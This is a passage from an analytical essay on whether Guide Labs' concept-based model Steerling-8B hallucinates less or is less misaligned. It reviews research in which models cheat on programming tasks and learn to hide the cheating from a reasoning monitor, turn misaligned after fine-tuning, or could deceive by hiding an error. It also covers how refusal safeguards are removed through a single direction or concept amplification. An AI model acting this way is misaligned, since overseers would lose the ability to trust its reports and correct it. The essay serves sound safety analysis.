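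During that run, alignment rose to nearly 4 in the first third and then fell, while concept loss dropped early and then slowly rose. Together with the late rise in independence loss, these changes suggest that more training alone doesn't guarantee a more readable model.

Ismail and colleagues had earlier reached a more modest conclusion. Larger models detected concepts about as well as smaller ones, and each concept's influence was about as concentrated on particular words, so only independence improved. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different measures, but together they are stronger evidence that models stay readable as they grow than that they become more readable.

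Madsen and colleagues also found that no one way of dividing a training budget between model size and text is best for every measure. Larger models had lower concept and independence losses, while more text mainly improved alignment between concepts and their names. A developer who cares more about that alignment than about separating known from unknown concepts might therefore train a smaller model on more text.

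### The distance to the frontier

All these comparisons come from Guide Labs. Anyone can rerun the benchmarks on the published weights, but checking the scaling study would mean training dozens of models. The outside study that compared Steerling-8B with Qwen was about correcting errors, not about how much ability a model loses by having a concept layer.

The models in the benchmark table are small and came out between 2023 and early 2025, so being competitive with them doesn't put Steerling-8B near the frontier of late 2026. The leading models now write and debug large programs, while Steerling-8B's base version solves fewer than one in ten of HumanEval's short programming exercises and 8.0% of the competition mathematics problems. The fifth premise is therefore false of this model for most demanding work, whatever the reason for its weakness.

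Madsen and colleagues expect the concept layer to take up less than 1% of the parameters in a frontier model, but this assumes that the list of concepts stays the same length, and they hope to expand it to millions. In a model as wide as Steerling-8B, each known concept needs 8,192 parameters, half to detect it and half for its embedding, so a million concepts would need about 8.2 billion, as many as the rest of the model. Guide Labs could store them more compactly, as it does with the unknown concepts, but in a small test this left more of each prediction to the residual. A longer list would also need more labels, and the study's computation budgets don't include labelling the text.

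## Whether concept-based models hallucinate less

The published benchmark results for Steerling-8B include no measure of hallucination, and neither do Sun and colleagues' results for the version of Llama 3 to which they added a concept layer. The claim that such models hallucinate less therefore rests on the argument that people can find and correct errors more easily in a model they can read. This could work in several ways, some of which would only help a reader catch a false statement after the model has written it. That is useful, but it doesn't make the model hallucinate less.

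### Where the claim comes from

In its post releasing Steerling-8B, Guide Labs promises that people can trace the model's output and edit its concepts, but doesn't mention hallucination. When the German magazine t3n (2026) reported the release, it added that the model should hallucinate less without any loss of quality, reasoning that black-box designs promote hallucinations.

Guide Labs has made similar claims more cautiously. When it announced its seed funding, the company said its approach makes it easier to identify the causes of wrong outputs and to notice when a model relies on a misleading signal. Plant and Guo say other models produce untraceable errors and that their chat product, Clarity, fixes this. Adebayo comes closest to the magazine's claim. He lists several failures of current models, including fabricated court rulings and false drug information given in reply to medically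 illogical requests, and says they occur because the models are opaque.

A model's opacity makes hallucinations hard to diagnose, but it doesn't explain why they happen. A spreadsheet that shows all its formulas still gives the wrong total if someone typed in the wrong price.

Adebayo's essay also makes a better argument. Researchers trained a model on taxi rides in Manhattan, and it gave almost perfect directions. But when they reconstructed its internal map of the city, they found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. A model trained to have a coherent map might make fewer mistakes, particularly on unusual routes. Steerling-8B's training doesn't impose that kind of structure, though, because its labels can indicate that a passage is about Manhattan but not which streets meet.

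### Why language models hallucinate

The best-known recent explanation of hallucination is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable and that later training and testing reward guessing.

The first part of the argument is about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday the way it can work out the plural of a word it has rarely seen. Suppose its training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these mentions are of people whose birthday comes up only once. By a standard result in statistics, the chance that the next mention would be of someone new is about 20%. The model can only guess a new person's birthday, and it will nearly always be wrong. Tatyana summarises the result in the newsletter *AI Concepts,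 Explained*: if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

This applies to a model that has finished pretraining and continues text as its training text would. A model can avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know, and the second part of the argument is about why models so rarely do. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance.

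IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes how guessing affects scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini almost always guessed and got 75% of the questions wrong, but scored slightly higher on accuracy than a smaller GPT-5 model. According to OpenAI's figures, o4-mini got 24% right and declined to answer 1%, while the GPT-5 model got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the GPT-5 model −4.

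Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. At 80% the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and at 70% it is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Changing the training itself is riskier. Santosh Vempala, one of the study's authors, told IBM that penalising "I don't know" less during pretraining might have other undesirable effects. Kate Soule, who works on IBM's models, pointed out that a model that answers every question with "I don't know" isn't very useful.

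Hallucinations have other causes too. The training text may be false or out of date. A model may have the right information and still go along with a user's mistake, as in Adebayo's drug example, or it may misread a document it is supposed to summarise.

A concept layer does little about most of these causes. It doesn't make a rare birthday appear more often in the training text, and the concept label "birth dates" doesn't contain the date. Guide Labs also didn't change the incentive to guess. The tests that Madsen and colleagues report give no credit for declining to answer, and the instruction data came from OLMo 3, an ordinary model.

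The order in which Steerling-8B fills in words might even make guessing harder to avoid. It starts with its most confident predictions, so it could write "was born in" and "on the" while the place and date are still blank. It must then fill those blanks even if its confidence is low. Ordinary models have a similar problem once they have written "was born in", and only a test could show whether Steerling-8B's is worse.

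### Looking up similar training text

Guide Labs' most direct argument about facts is that people can better judge whether to believe a claim if they can see where in the training text it came from. In Clarity, clicking on part of an answer brings up the training passages most similar to it.

Guide Labs prepared the search while labelling the training text. For each of about 11 billion chunks, the annotator (the small model that assigned the concept labels) also produced an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. At full precision, these lists would take up about 45 terabytes. Guide Labs compressed each list from 4,096 bytes to 64 and sorted the lists into clusters, so that a search checks only the few clusters nearest to the query. The index for the pretraining text takes up 808 gigabytes on disk.

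When someone wants to trace an answer, the program does the following.

1. It splits the answer into chunks.
2. It runs each chunk through Steerling-8B and averages the hidden states, which gives one list of 4,096 numbers.
3. A small network with about 15 million parameters converts this into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that it can be compared with the index.
4. The program searches the nearest clusters and returns the passages whose lists point in the most similar direction.

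The small network in the third step learned to imitate the annotator. Its training loss was

1 − cos(ê, e*),

where ê is the network's output and e* is the annotator's embedding for the same chunk. The loss is zero when the two point in the same direction.

Madsen and colleagues say the result shows similarity, not causation, and call it a "scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". Earlier statements from the company made causal claims, which a similarity search can't support. Guide Labs wrote in March 2026 about tracing an output to the specific training documents "that shaped it", and Adebayo wrote of finding the documents that "drove it". But a model might have learned a date from an encyclopaedia, for example, while the most similar passage is a forum post with the same wording. Removing the forum post and retraining the model might not change the model's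 answer.

The search may not even show which passages are similar in Steerling-8B's own representation. Madsen and colleagues say that retrieval is meaningful if the scores reflect the model's own representation, and that this is guaranteed when the same network encodes the passages and makes the predictions. But the index contains embeddings from the annotator, which is a different model. The scores therefore depend partly on the annotator's representation, so the system lacks this guarantee.

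They report a search recall of 96.8%. To get this figure, they searched for each of 1,000 chunks already in the index and counted how often it appeared among its own top ten results. This is good evidence that the compression and clustering lose little, but it doesn't measure factual accuracy, because it doesn't test whether the passages found for a new answer support the answer's claims. It also doesn't seem to test the small network, since the chunks already had embeddings in the index.

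In one example from the March post, the model wrote "Barack Obama was the 44th US president". The passages shown with this sentence seem to be about Abraham Lincoln, and one says that he was the 16th president. They are similar to the sentence but don't support it. If the model had written "45th", the search would probably have returned the same passages.

The search also looks for text that resembles the model's answer, not the user's question. If the model repeats a myth, a web page that repeats it may rank above one that corrects it. It is useful for a reader to see that the top result is a joke or ten years old, but several serious-looking passages that agree with the model may make the reader more confident in a false claim.

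For names, dates and quotations, an exact search may be better. Madsen and colleagues mention OLMoTrace, which finds passages in the training text that match a model's output word for word. It needs access to the training text but no concept layer. Researchers could compare the two tools by giving people a mix of true and false answers and measuring how many false ones they catch and how many true ones they wrongly reject with each.

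### An invented scientist

Concept attribution, which breaks a prediction down into each concept's contribution, might show that an irrelevant concept influenced an answer. But most of Steerling-8B's named concepts are topics, and an answer can be on the right topic and still be false.

Suppose a model writes two short biographies. In the first, it correctly states that the chemist Dorothy Hodgkin was born in Cairo and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1964. In the second, it states that Marta Lindholm, a person we made up, was born in Uppsala and won the same prize in 1961. Concepts such as "crystallography", "biographies of scientists" and "scientific prizes" would probably be active in both.

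The concepts may not help explain the choice of year either. Suppose that "scientific prizes" adds 2.0 to the logit of every year in the 20th century. It would be near the top of the list of concepts for both "1964" and "1961", but it wouldn't affect which of them the model outputs, because it raises both equally. What determines the year may be spread over many unnamed concepts and the residual, the part of the hidden state that no concept accounts for. So a person could read every named concept correctly and still not notice that one of the two women doesn't exist.

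The two biographies might differ elsewhere in the concept layer. The model has presumably read a lot about Hodgkin and nothing about Lindholm, so the biographies could differ in how active some unnamed concepts are or in the size of the residual. This would be easy to check with a few hundred real and invented names. The search for similar training text might also help, because a reader could notice that none of the passages mentions Lindholm. But a search that compares general meaning could miss the only passage about a real but obscure scientist.

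Attribution should work better when the model has confused two subjects. For example, if someone asks for a child's dose of a medicine and "veterinary medicine" is one of the main concepts behind the answer, they have good reason to check whether the dose is meant for an animal.

Such warnings are less useful the more often they also appear with correct answers. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that an out-of-place concept shows up in 30% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. A reader who checked every answer with such a concept would check 140 answers and find 60 errors. This is much better than checking answers at random, but it misses the other 140 errors. Nobody has reported the real percentages for Steerling-8B.

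When the model has a source to work from, input attribution may be more useful than concepts. For example, a company report might give a 3% fall in sales, but the model writes 8% in its summary. Someone could replace the report's sentence about sales with mask tokens, which Steerling-8B has learned to treat as missing words, and see how much the logit of "8" changes. If it hardly changes, the number probably didn't come from that sentence. This wouldn't catch every error, because a model that misreads a sentence is still influenced by it. But it tests whether the source affected the claim, which is closer to what a reader wants to know than a list of topics. When Plant and Guo launched Clarity in June 2026, they listed input attribution as an upcoming feature.

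### Recognising an unfamiliar subject

A variable that showed whether the model has enough information to answer would be more useful than one for any topic. If it could make the model decline to answer when it lacked that information, the model would make fewer false statements without readers having to check anything.

Guide Labs couldn't have included a concept for unfamiliar subjects in its original list, because its system labelled the training text before Steerling-8B existed. Such a system can label a text as being about crystallography, but whether that subject is unfamiliar depends on what a particular model has learned.

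Ordinary models seem to learn something like this without being specifically trained to. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models about films, songs, cities and sports players, and sorted the names into known and unknown by whether the models could recall facts about them. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some features that were active for known names and others that were active for unknown names, in all four categories.

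These features also affected the behavior of the chat version of the model. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened a feature for unknown names, the model declined to answer questions about known names. When they strengthened one for known names, it invented answers about unknown names. This is much stronger evidence than a probe that only detects unfamiliar names would give, because changing the feature changed whether the model answered.

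Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially suppressed the default features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

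The same study shows how the mechanism can fail. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. The researchers' explanation is that his name was familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, although the model didn't know his papers well enough to name one. A concept for "unfamiliar person" would have missed this error, because the person was familiar and the fact wasn't. (Anthropic traced these mechanisms in a simplified copy of the model and for a small number of prompts, so they may not explain most hallucinations.)

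Guide Labs could try to add a "doesn't know the answer" concept at a later stage of training. It could ask Steerling-8B many thousands of questions, record which ones the model gets right, and use the results as labels for the concept. It would also have to train the model to decline when the concept is active, since detecting ignorance doesn't by itself change the answer. It would have to repeat the questions after each major stage of training, because the model's knowledge changes.

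In *Features as Rewards* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire used internal signals to reduce hallucination in an ordinary model. It trained probes on the hidden states of Google's Gemma 3 12B to find claims in the model's answers that were probably false. It then trained the model to correct or withdraw doubtful claims, using the probes' readings as rewards. Goodfire reports that the new model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original and did about as well on standard benchmarks. The probes also ran while the model wrote, so the improvement doesn't come from the training alone.

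Training with rewards like these could change the readings without making the model more truthful, which is the danger behind the "most forbidden technique". Goodfire took its readings from a frozen copy of the original model, whose hidden states the training can't alter. The trained model could still learn to phrase false claims in ways that the copy doesn't flag, so it is important to check the final answers against outside sources.

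This is the strongest evidence so far that reading a model's internals can reduce hallucination, and it comes from a model without a concept layer. That weakens the case that a model must have named concepts from the start for this to work. To make that case, Guide Labs would have to show that a built-in concept for missing knowledge is more accurate than a probe or less likely to be distorted by training.

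### Editing a wrong answer

Editing a concept can correct a wrong answer if the model has learned the right one but ranks it lower. Suppose someone planning a trip to the Caucasus asks for the capital of Georgia. The model gives "Atlanta" a logit of 5.0 and "Tbilisi" 4.0, but 2.0 of the logit for "Atlanta" comes from the concept "US states", which adds nothing to "Tbilisi". Setting that concept to zero lowers "Atlanta" to 3.0, so the model answers "Tbilisi".

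No such edit will work for Marta Lindholm's prize. Lowering "scientific prizes" makes every year less likely by the same amount, and no year is correct. Lowering "biographies of scientists" might make the model change the subject. The only good answer is that the model has no information about her, and the person can get that answer only if they already know something is wrong.

Even when the subject is a real person, the concepts may be too broad to change one fact. If the model gives the wrong year for Hodgkin's prize, a user would need a concept that favours 1964 over other years. Steerling-8B's list has tens of thousands of topics, but it can't have a concept for every fact. It would usually be easier to put the right date in the prompt or correct the text by hand.

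Neither of Plant and Guo's two demonstrations corrects a factual error. In one, they ask about the fauna of Africa, amplify the concept "Marine Sea Life" and get an answer about fish. In the other, they make a description of a computer scientist gender-neutral. These edits change the subject or the style, and they could introduce errors. For example, a model steered toward sea life might name species that don't live near Africa. Nobody checked the steered answers for accuracy.

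*Interpretability without actionability* reports failed attempts to correct errors in Steerling-8B and Qwen. These failures are another reason to doubt that editing would reliably fix false answers.

### The missing experiment

Testing whether a concept layer reduces hallucination would require comparing two models that differ only in that layer. Guide Labs has trained small models with and without the layer, but its larger study compared them on how well they predict text. That measure could miss a difference in hallucination, because it covers every token, including commas and common words, while a false statement may depend on a single name or date.

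Guide Labs could start by counting how often several thousand simple facts, such as birthplaces and publication dates, appear in the training text. It could then ask both models, with and without concepts, about facts that appear once, ten times and a hundred times. If Kalai and colleagues are right, both should do badly on facts that appear only once. If the concept layer helped mainly with the more common facts, it would probably be reducing confusion between subjects rather than supplying missing knowledge.

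For larger models that can follow instructions, the test should count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, because a model can make fewer false statements just by answering less often. For example, the ordinary model might get 40% of the questions right and 50% wrong, and decline 10%, while the concept model gets 30% right and 30% wrong, and declines 40%. To compare them at the same refusal rate, the researchers should let the ordinary model withdraw the answers it is least confident about until it too declines 40%. If it then gets 35% right and 25% wrong, it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the concept model, whose apparent advantage came entirely from declining more often.

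The comparison should also include an ordinary model with a probe for doubtful claims, because that alternative requires fewer resources. The researchers should test the concept model both with and without a person editing its concepts. That person shouldn't see the correct answers, since in practice someone who knew the answer wouldn't need to ask the model.

Researchers should also have both models summarise documents, then count the claims in the summaries that the documents don't support. A model that answers questions well from memory can still invent details in a summary, so both tests are needed.

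## Whether concept-based models are less misaligned

A model that gets its facts right can still do harm. It may give harmful answers when users ask for them. It may pick up a bad trait during training, such as hostility, that shows up in its answers on unrelated subjects. Or it may deceive people deliberately, for example by hiding a mistake from the person who would correct it. A concept that helps with one of these problems may not help with the others.

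| Problem | What a concept would have to represent | Does Steerling-8B have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Whether a request or an answer would help someone cause harm | Probably in part, through topics such as weapons |
| Acquired traits | A change of character that appears across many subjects | Perhaps in part, through its labels for tone |
| Deception | Whether the model is trying to make someone believe something false | Unlikely, because its labels come from the text alone |

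The published tests of concept-based models concern mainly harmful answers. Most of what we know about editing acquired traits comes from ordinary models.

### The eight alignment labels

Only 8 of Steerling-8B's 33,732 labels are specifically for alignment. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) describes alignment as one of four groups of labels, alongside content, tone and demographic references, but doesn't list the alignment labels. Guide Labs has mentioned "toxicity" as a supervised concept, so it is probably one of them.

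According to Madsen and colleagues, Guide Labs drew up a fixed list of categories and asked a language model which were relevant to each chunk of text. The labels therefore record what a passage is about. If one of the eight is "deception", a report on a fraud trial, a novel about a con man and a guide to spotting scams could all get it, although none of them is meant to deceive anyone. A forged invoice that looks genuine probably wouldn't get the label, even though it is meant to deceive.

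Eight labels may be enough for harmful answers, since the ordinary topic labels help too. But the published measures can't show how well the model detects these eight. The concept loss of 0.002 is an average over all 33,732 labels. If the model did no better on the eight than giving each a probability of 50%, they would add only 8 × 0.69 / 33,732, or less than 0.0002, to that average. The study in which people judged concept names included only 100 concepts, so it probably included none of the eight. Guide Labs could settle this by reporting the model's accuracy on each one.

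### A chatbot with concepts for harm

Sun and colleagues built concepts for harm directly into a chatbot by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, with a concept layer of four variables, on the ToxicDPOqa and toxic-chat datasets. One variable is active when the user's request is harmless and another when it is harmful. The other two control the reply, which becomes harmless when one is raised and toxic when the other is.

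The chatbot distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with 99.96% accuracy on the test set. In Sun and colleagues' example, the reading for harm rises as the model processes words like "kill" and "people".

Accuracy this high suggests that the test was easy. For example, if most of the harmful requests came from one dataset and most of the harmless ones from the other, the variable could largely separate them by style. A harder test would include harmful requests in polite language and harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program.

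When Sun and colleagues edited the variables for the reply, the chatbot followed the edit 91.4% of the time. This is good control, but the score combines edits toward harmless replies with edits toward toxic ones, and only the rate for harmless replies matters for safety. If the tests were split evenly, the chatbot might have followed every edit toward a toxic reply and only 83% of those toward a harmless one, or the other way round.

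Detecting a harmful request doesn't by itself change the answer in this design, because a person sets the variables for the reply. A developer could automate this with a rule that raises the variable for harmless replies whenever the one for harmful requests is active. But a separate classifier could also block harmful requests to an ordinary chatbot. Sun and colleagues don't compare their chatbot with one protected by such a classifier, or with the version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Their test shows that people can use named variables to control whether a model's replies are harmful, but not that the model is safer than an ordinary chatbot.

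### Auditing and suppressing in Steerling-8B

In March 2026, Guide Labs demonstrated a procedure in which a person first looks at the concepts behind a harmful output and the training passages most similar to it, then changes the concepts while the model is writing, without retraining the model.

Guide Labs says that harmful outputs trace back to forums, guides and other documents in the training text. A developer who finds a guide to making weapons there might remove it before training the next model. But the search for such documents measures only similarity. A model can also combine several harmless chemistry texts into a dangerous answer, in which case there may be no single document to remove.

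The second stage has two methods. Suppression lowers the concepts that were active during the harmful output. Response steering copies the concept activations of a reply the developer wants, such as "I cannot help with that", and imposes them on the model when it answers a harmful prompt. All the before-and-after examples in the post use response steering. When someone asked how to make an explosive device from household materials, the steered model wrote "I can not help with that."

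That is almost word for word the reply whose activations were copied. Nobody has to read the activations to copy them, so the method would work just as well if every concept had the wrong name. The result is therefore evidence that the concept layer controls the output, but not that the named concepts are helpful. Suppression is a better test of the names because a person has to use them to decide which concepts to lower.

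Guide Labs also went beyond individual examples by testing prompts sampled from WildGuard, a public dataset of harmful and harmless requests, in categories including weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. The share of prompts that produced a harmful response fell from 80% to 29%. This is a large improvement, although the remaining rate is still more than a third of the original.

The post doesn't report how many prompts it used. The margin of error around 29% would be about nine percentage points with 100 prompts and about 13 with 50. It is also unclear whether the 29% rate came from using suppression and response steering together or from each separately. Guide Labs describes the condition as the two together, but its chart caption says that both approaches achieved the reduction. A drop to 29% from suppression alone would be much stronger evidence for the named concepts than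 a drop due mostly to response steering.

Guide Labs also reports that concept control did better than fine-tuning a LLaMA base model with about eight billion parameters on 10,000 corrective examples. But the two models differ in their training text and abilities as well as in how developers tried to make them safe. It would be fairer to compare concept control with fine-tuning Steerling-8B on the same examples, or with simply instructing it to refuse harmful requests, since prompting has been hard to beat in other steering tests.

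The most important missing number is how often concept control makes the model refuse harmless requests. A model that refused every prompt would have an attack success rate of zero. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. At Guide Labs' rates, concept control would reduce the harmful responses from eight to about three. If it also blocked 5% of the 990 harmless requests, about 50 of those would go unanswered. WildGuard includes harmless requests, some written to look suspicious, so Guide Labs could measure the refusal rate with the same dataset.

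It would also help to know how dangerous the harmful responses were. The base model's answer to the question about explosives mentioned clothespins and bottle caps, and said to put the items together in the right way. The answer complied with a harmful request but would hardly help anyone build a bomb. Stopping a weak model from giving such answers may be easier than stopping a capable model from giving useful ones.

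Guide Labs calls this an initial evaluation and says it has only begun to stress-test the method. It made stronger claims when it later launched its product Clarity, saying that suppressing concepts lets customers align a product without training. Its example was the description of a computer scientist that became gender-neutral after suppression, and it concluded that people could have more confidence in the chatbot's ability to support hiring.

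After a concept is suppressed, a model can stop writing "he" and still rate men more highly. The bias would then be harder to notice, because the wording that revealed it would be gone. To find out whether this happens, someone would have to submit the same applications under male and female names, with and without suppression, and compare the ratings.

### Traits that models pick up in training

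There is better evidence that concept-level edits can correct traits a model acquired in training, but it comes from ordinary models rather than concept-based ones. Interest in these traits grew after Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) published *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards, the model gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave alarming answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions.

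A developer who tested this model only on programming would miss most of the problem. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause by using a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after this kind of fine-tuning. One feature that became more active, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. The original model began to give misaligned answers when they strengthened this feature, and a misaligned model gave fewer of them when they weakened it.

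The edits in both directions are good evidence that the feature affects the behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples also largely restored its alignment. One argument for concept edits is that retraining takes thousands of examples, and this result weakens that argument, at least for traits a model has acquired recently.

Around the same time, Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported a similar finding in an open model in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They extracted a direction from one misaligned version of Qwen 2.5 14B and used it to remove much of the misalignment from versions fine-tuned on different data. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's result depends on GPT-4o or on one particular sparse autoencoder, though the study isn't an exact replication.

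Preventing a trait may be better than removing it later. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), Casademunt, Juang and colleagues look for directions in a model's hidden states that correspond to unwanted concepts, then remove those directions throughout fine-tuning. If v is a direction of length 1, the program replaces each hidden state h with

h − (h · v) × v.

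For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Strengthening the concept at that point during fine-tuning does little to help the model learn the task, because the program deletes the concept before later layers can use it. The model has to learn the task in some other way. After fine-tuning, the program stops removing anything.

On the insecure-code data, the method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was trained on. It also helped in two other tasks in which a model could learn either the intended rule or a misleading shortcut. It didn't require changing the training data, which is useful when nobody knows which examples cause the problem. However, recognising the unwanted concepts depends on people or language models describing directions correctly.

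*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, starts with a description of a trait such as evil, flattery or a tendency to make things up. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposing instructions, for example to be malicious and to be kind. The persona vector is the difference between the mean hidden states of the model being studied under the two kinds of instruction.

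The experiments used Qwen and Llama models with seven and eight billion parameters. When fine-tuning moved a model's hidden states along a trait's persona vector, the model usually showed more of that trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning reduced the trait but could also lower the model's score on general knowledge. Adding the vector during fine-tuning worked better.

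Adding "evil" to a model during fine-tuning can leave it less evil than ordinary fine-tuning would. Suppose that matching the training data requires an "evil" reading of 5 and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the model until it supplies the other 4 itself. If the program adds the 4 instead, fine-tuning doesn't need to raise the model's own reading, which is still about 1 when the program stops. Removing a concept during fine-tuning, as Casademunt and colleagues do, has a similar effect, because in both cases learning the trait does less to help the model match the training data.

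None of these studies needed a model with a built-in concept layer, so they support the idea that editing concepts can reduce misalignment, but not that designers have to build the concepts into the model in advance.

A concept layer might still help developers find traits they didn't think to look for. The persona vector method needs a description of the trait first. With Steerling-8B, a developer could run the same prompts before and after fine-tuning and list the named concepts that changed most. OpenAI's researchers did much the same with a sparse autoencoder, but they had to work out what the features meant afterwards. The developer would need to check the list on new prompts, because even a 1% false alarm rate across 33,732 concepts would produce more than 300 false alarms.

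To test this, Guide Labs could fine-tune Steerling-8B on bad medical advice, for example, and check whether named concepts reveal a change in its answers on other subjects. Insecure code would be a poor choice because the model struggles to write working code. Guide Labs could then repeat the fine-tuning while suppressing those concepts, and compare the results with suppressing the same number of random ones. Suppressing concepts only at the last step probably wouldn't be enough, because the model could still learn the behavior in earlier layers and express it through the residual.

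### The difference between a topic and an intention

The best objection to using named concepts against deception is that a label for what a text is about doesn't reveal what the model is trying to do. Suppose a model that keeps a company's accounts makes an error, then writes "All payments match the invoices". The concepts for accounting and formal tone will be active, just as they would be if the sentence were true, and a concept for texts about fraud might stay at zero. That concept might be active if the model instead admitted the error and warned that it could look like fraud.

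Adding more topics wouldn't help much. A useful label would have to depend on whether what the model writes differs from what it represents as true, and why. For example, a model writing a villain's lines in a play can write false statements without deceiving anyone. Guide Labs' annotator sees a chunk of text written by somebody else, so it can't compare what Steerling-8B writes with what Steerling-8B represents as true.

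Developers could add such a concept later, using examples of the model's own behaviour. Research on ordinary models suggests this might work. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B, using contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest. When tested on other kinds of deception, such as concealing insider trading, the probes had AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, they caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

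These results are impressive, but the researchers consider them insufficient for a robust defence. Part of the difficulty is that deception is rare. If 100 of a million answers are deceptive, a probe that catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 1% of honest answers would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Researchers can also easily collect examples of lies they instructed a model to tell, but a model that deceives people without being instructed to may represent deception differently.

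A built-in concept trained on the same examples would have these problems too. It might have an advantage because a person could edit it as well as read it. But lowering a "deception" variable might only change how the model words a lie, particularly if earlier layers had already determined that it would lie. A test of the edit should measure whether the model discloses the accounting error more often afterward, rather than whether it writes fewer words connected with dishonesty.

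### Training a reading and training against it

Training can also destroy a warning sign, which is the danger of the "most forbidden technique". Suppose training gives a model 10 points for cheating on a task and 6 for doing it honestly, and either way subtracts 10 times its "deception" reading. The table shows three ways the model might behave.

| Behaviour | Points for the task | "Deception" reading | Total |
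|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating openly | 10 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Honest work | 6 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Cheating with a low reading | 10 | 0.1 | 9 |

The penalty makes honest work score higher than open cheating, so it may help at first. But if training happens to produce a way of cheating that doesn't raise the reading, that behaviour gets the highest total score.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) observed something like this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They were training a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, and it sometimes cheated on programming tasks. When they penalised it for reasoning that mentioned cheating, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it. The experiment used written reasoning rather than a concept layer, but training can change what either one shows developers without changing the model's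 behaviour.

*simulus shortform* likened Steerling-8B's concept loss to this kind of training, but the concept loss rewards a reading for matching its label. That should make the reading more accurate as long as the labels are right.

The labels are the weak point, particularly if developers start labelling the model's own answers. People will miss some of its lies and label them honest, and training will then lower the "deception" reading on the lies that people find hardest to detect. Developers could reduce this risk by training only on cases where they know the truth, such as tasks in which they planted the error. They could also keep some readings out of training and use them only as a check.

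A team that trains ten models and releases the one with the lowest "deception" reading may pick the one whose deception is best hidden. The risk is smaller than if the team penalized that reading directly during training, because it is choosing among ten models instead of adjusting a single model millions of times.

### The same control can increase harm

Sun and colleagues' chatbot has a variable for toxic replies, so anyone who can edit its concept layer can make it toxic. Guide Labs' steering method can also amplify a concept as well as suppress it. The weights of Steerling-8B are public, so Guide Labs can't stop people who run the model on their own computers from amplifying concepts such as weapons.

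People can also remove safeguards from models that aren't concept-based. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each one, they found a direction in the model's internal activations whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless ones. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. A searchable list of named concepts makes misuse more convenient, but probably enables little that wasn't already possible.

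A company that runs the model on its own servers has more control. It could let customers suppress harmful concepts but not amplify them, and prevent them from adjusting some concepts at all. It would also have to consider combinations, since amplifying several harmless-looking concepts together might have a similar effect to amplifying a harmful one.

Suppression can also cause harm by accident, because a concept for a dangerous topic covers warnings as well as instructions. Suppressing a concept for self-harm may stop the model from describing methods, but it may also stop it from detecting that a user is in danger and suggesting where to get help. A safety test should therefore count the good answers the edit removes as well as the bad ones.

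### Plans that the concept layer may not show

Steerling-8B's concept layer comes after all 32 of its ordinary layers, so a plan may form before anything appears in the concept layer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives a harmless example of planning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes are often active in its internal state before it starts the second line, several words before the rhyme appears in the text.

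A concept layer at the end might not show a plan like this at the point where it forms, because the final hidden state mainly has to predict the next word. Researchers can still probe the earlier layers, as they would in any other model, but then they are relying on the probes rather than the built-in concepts to find the plan. Mack and colleagues' design addresses the problem more directly by putting readable features in every layer. However, those features don't have names in advance, and the model's attention parts can still pass information around them.

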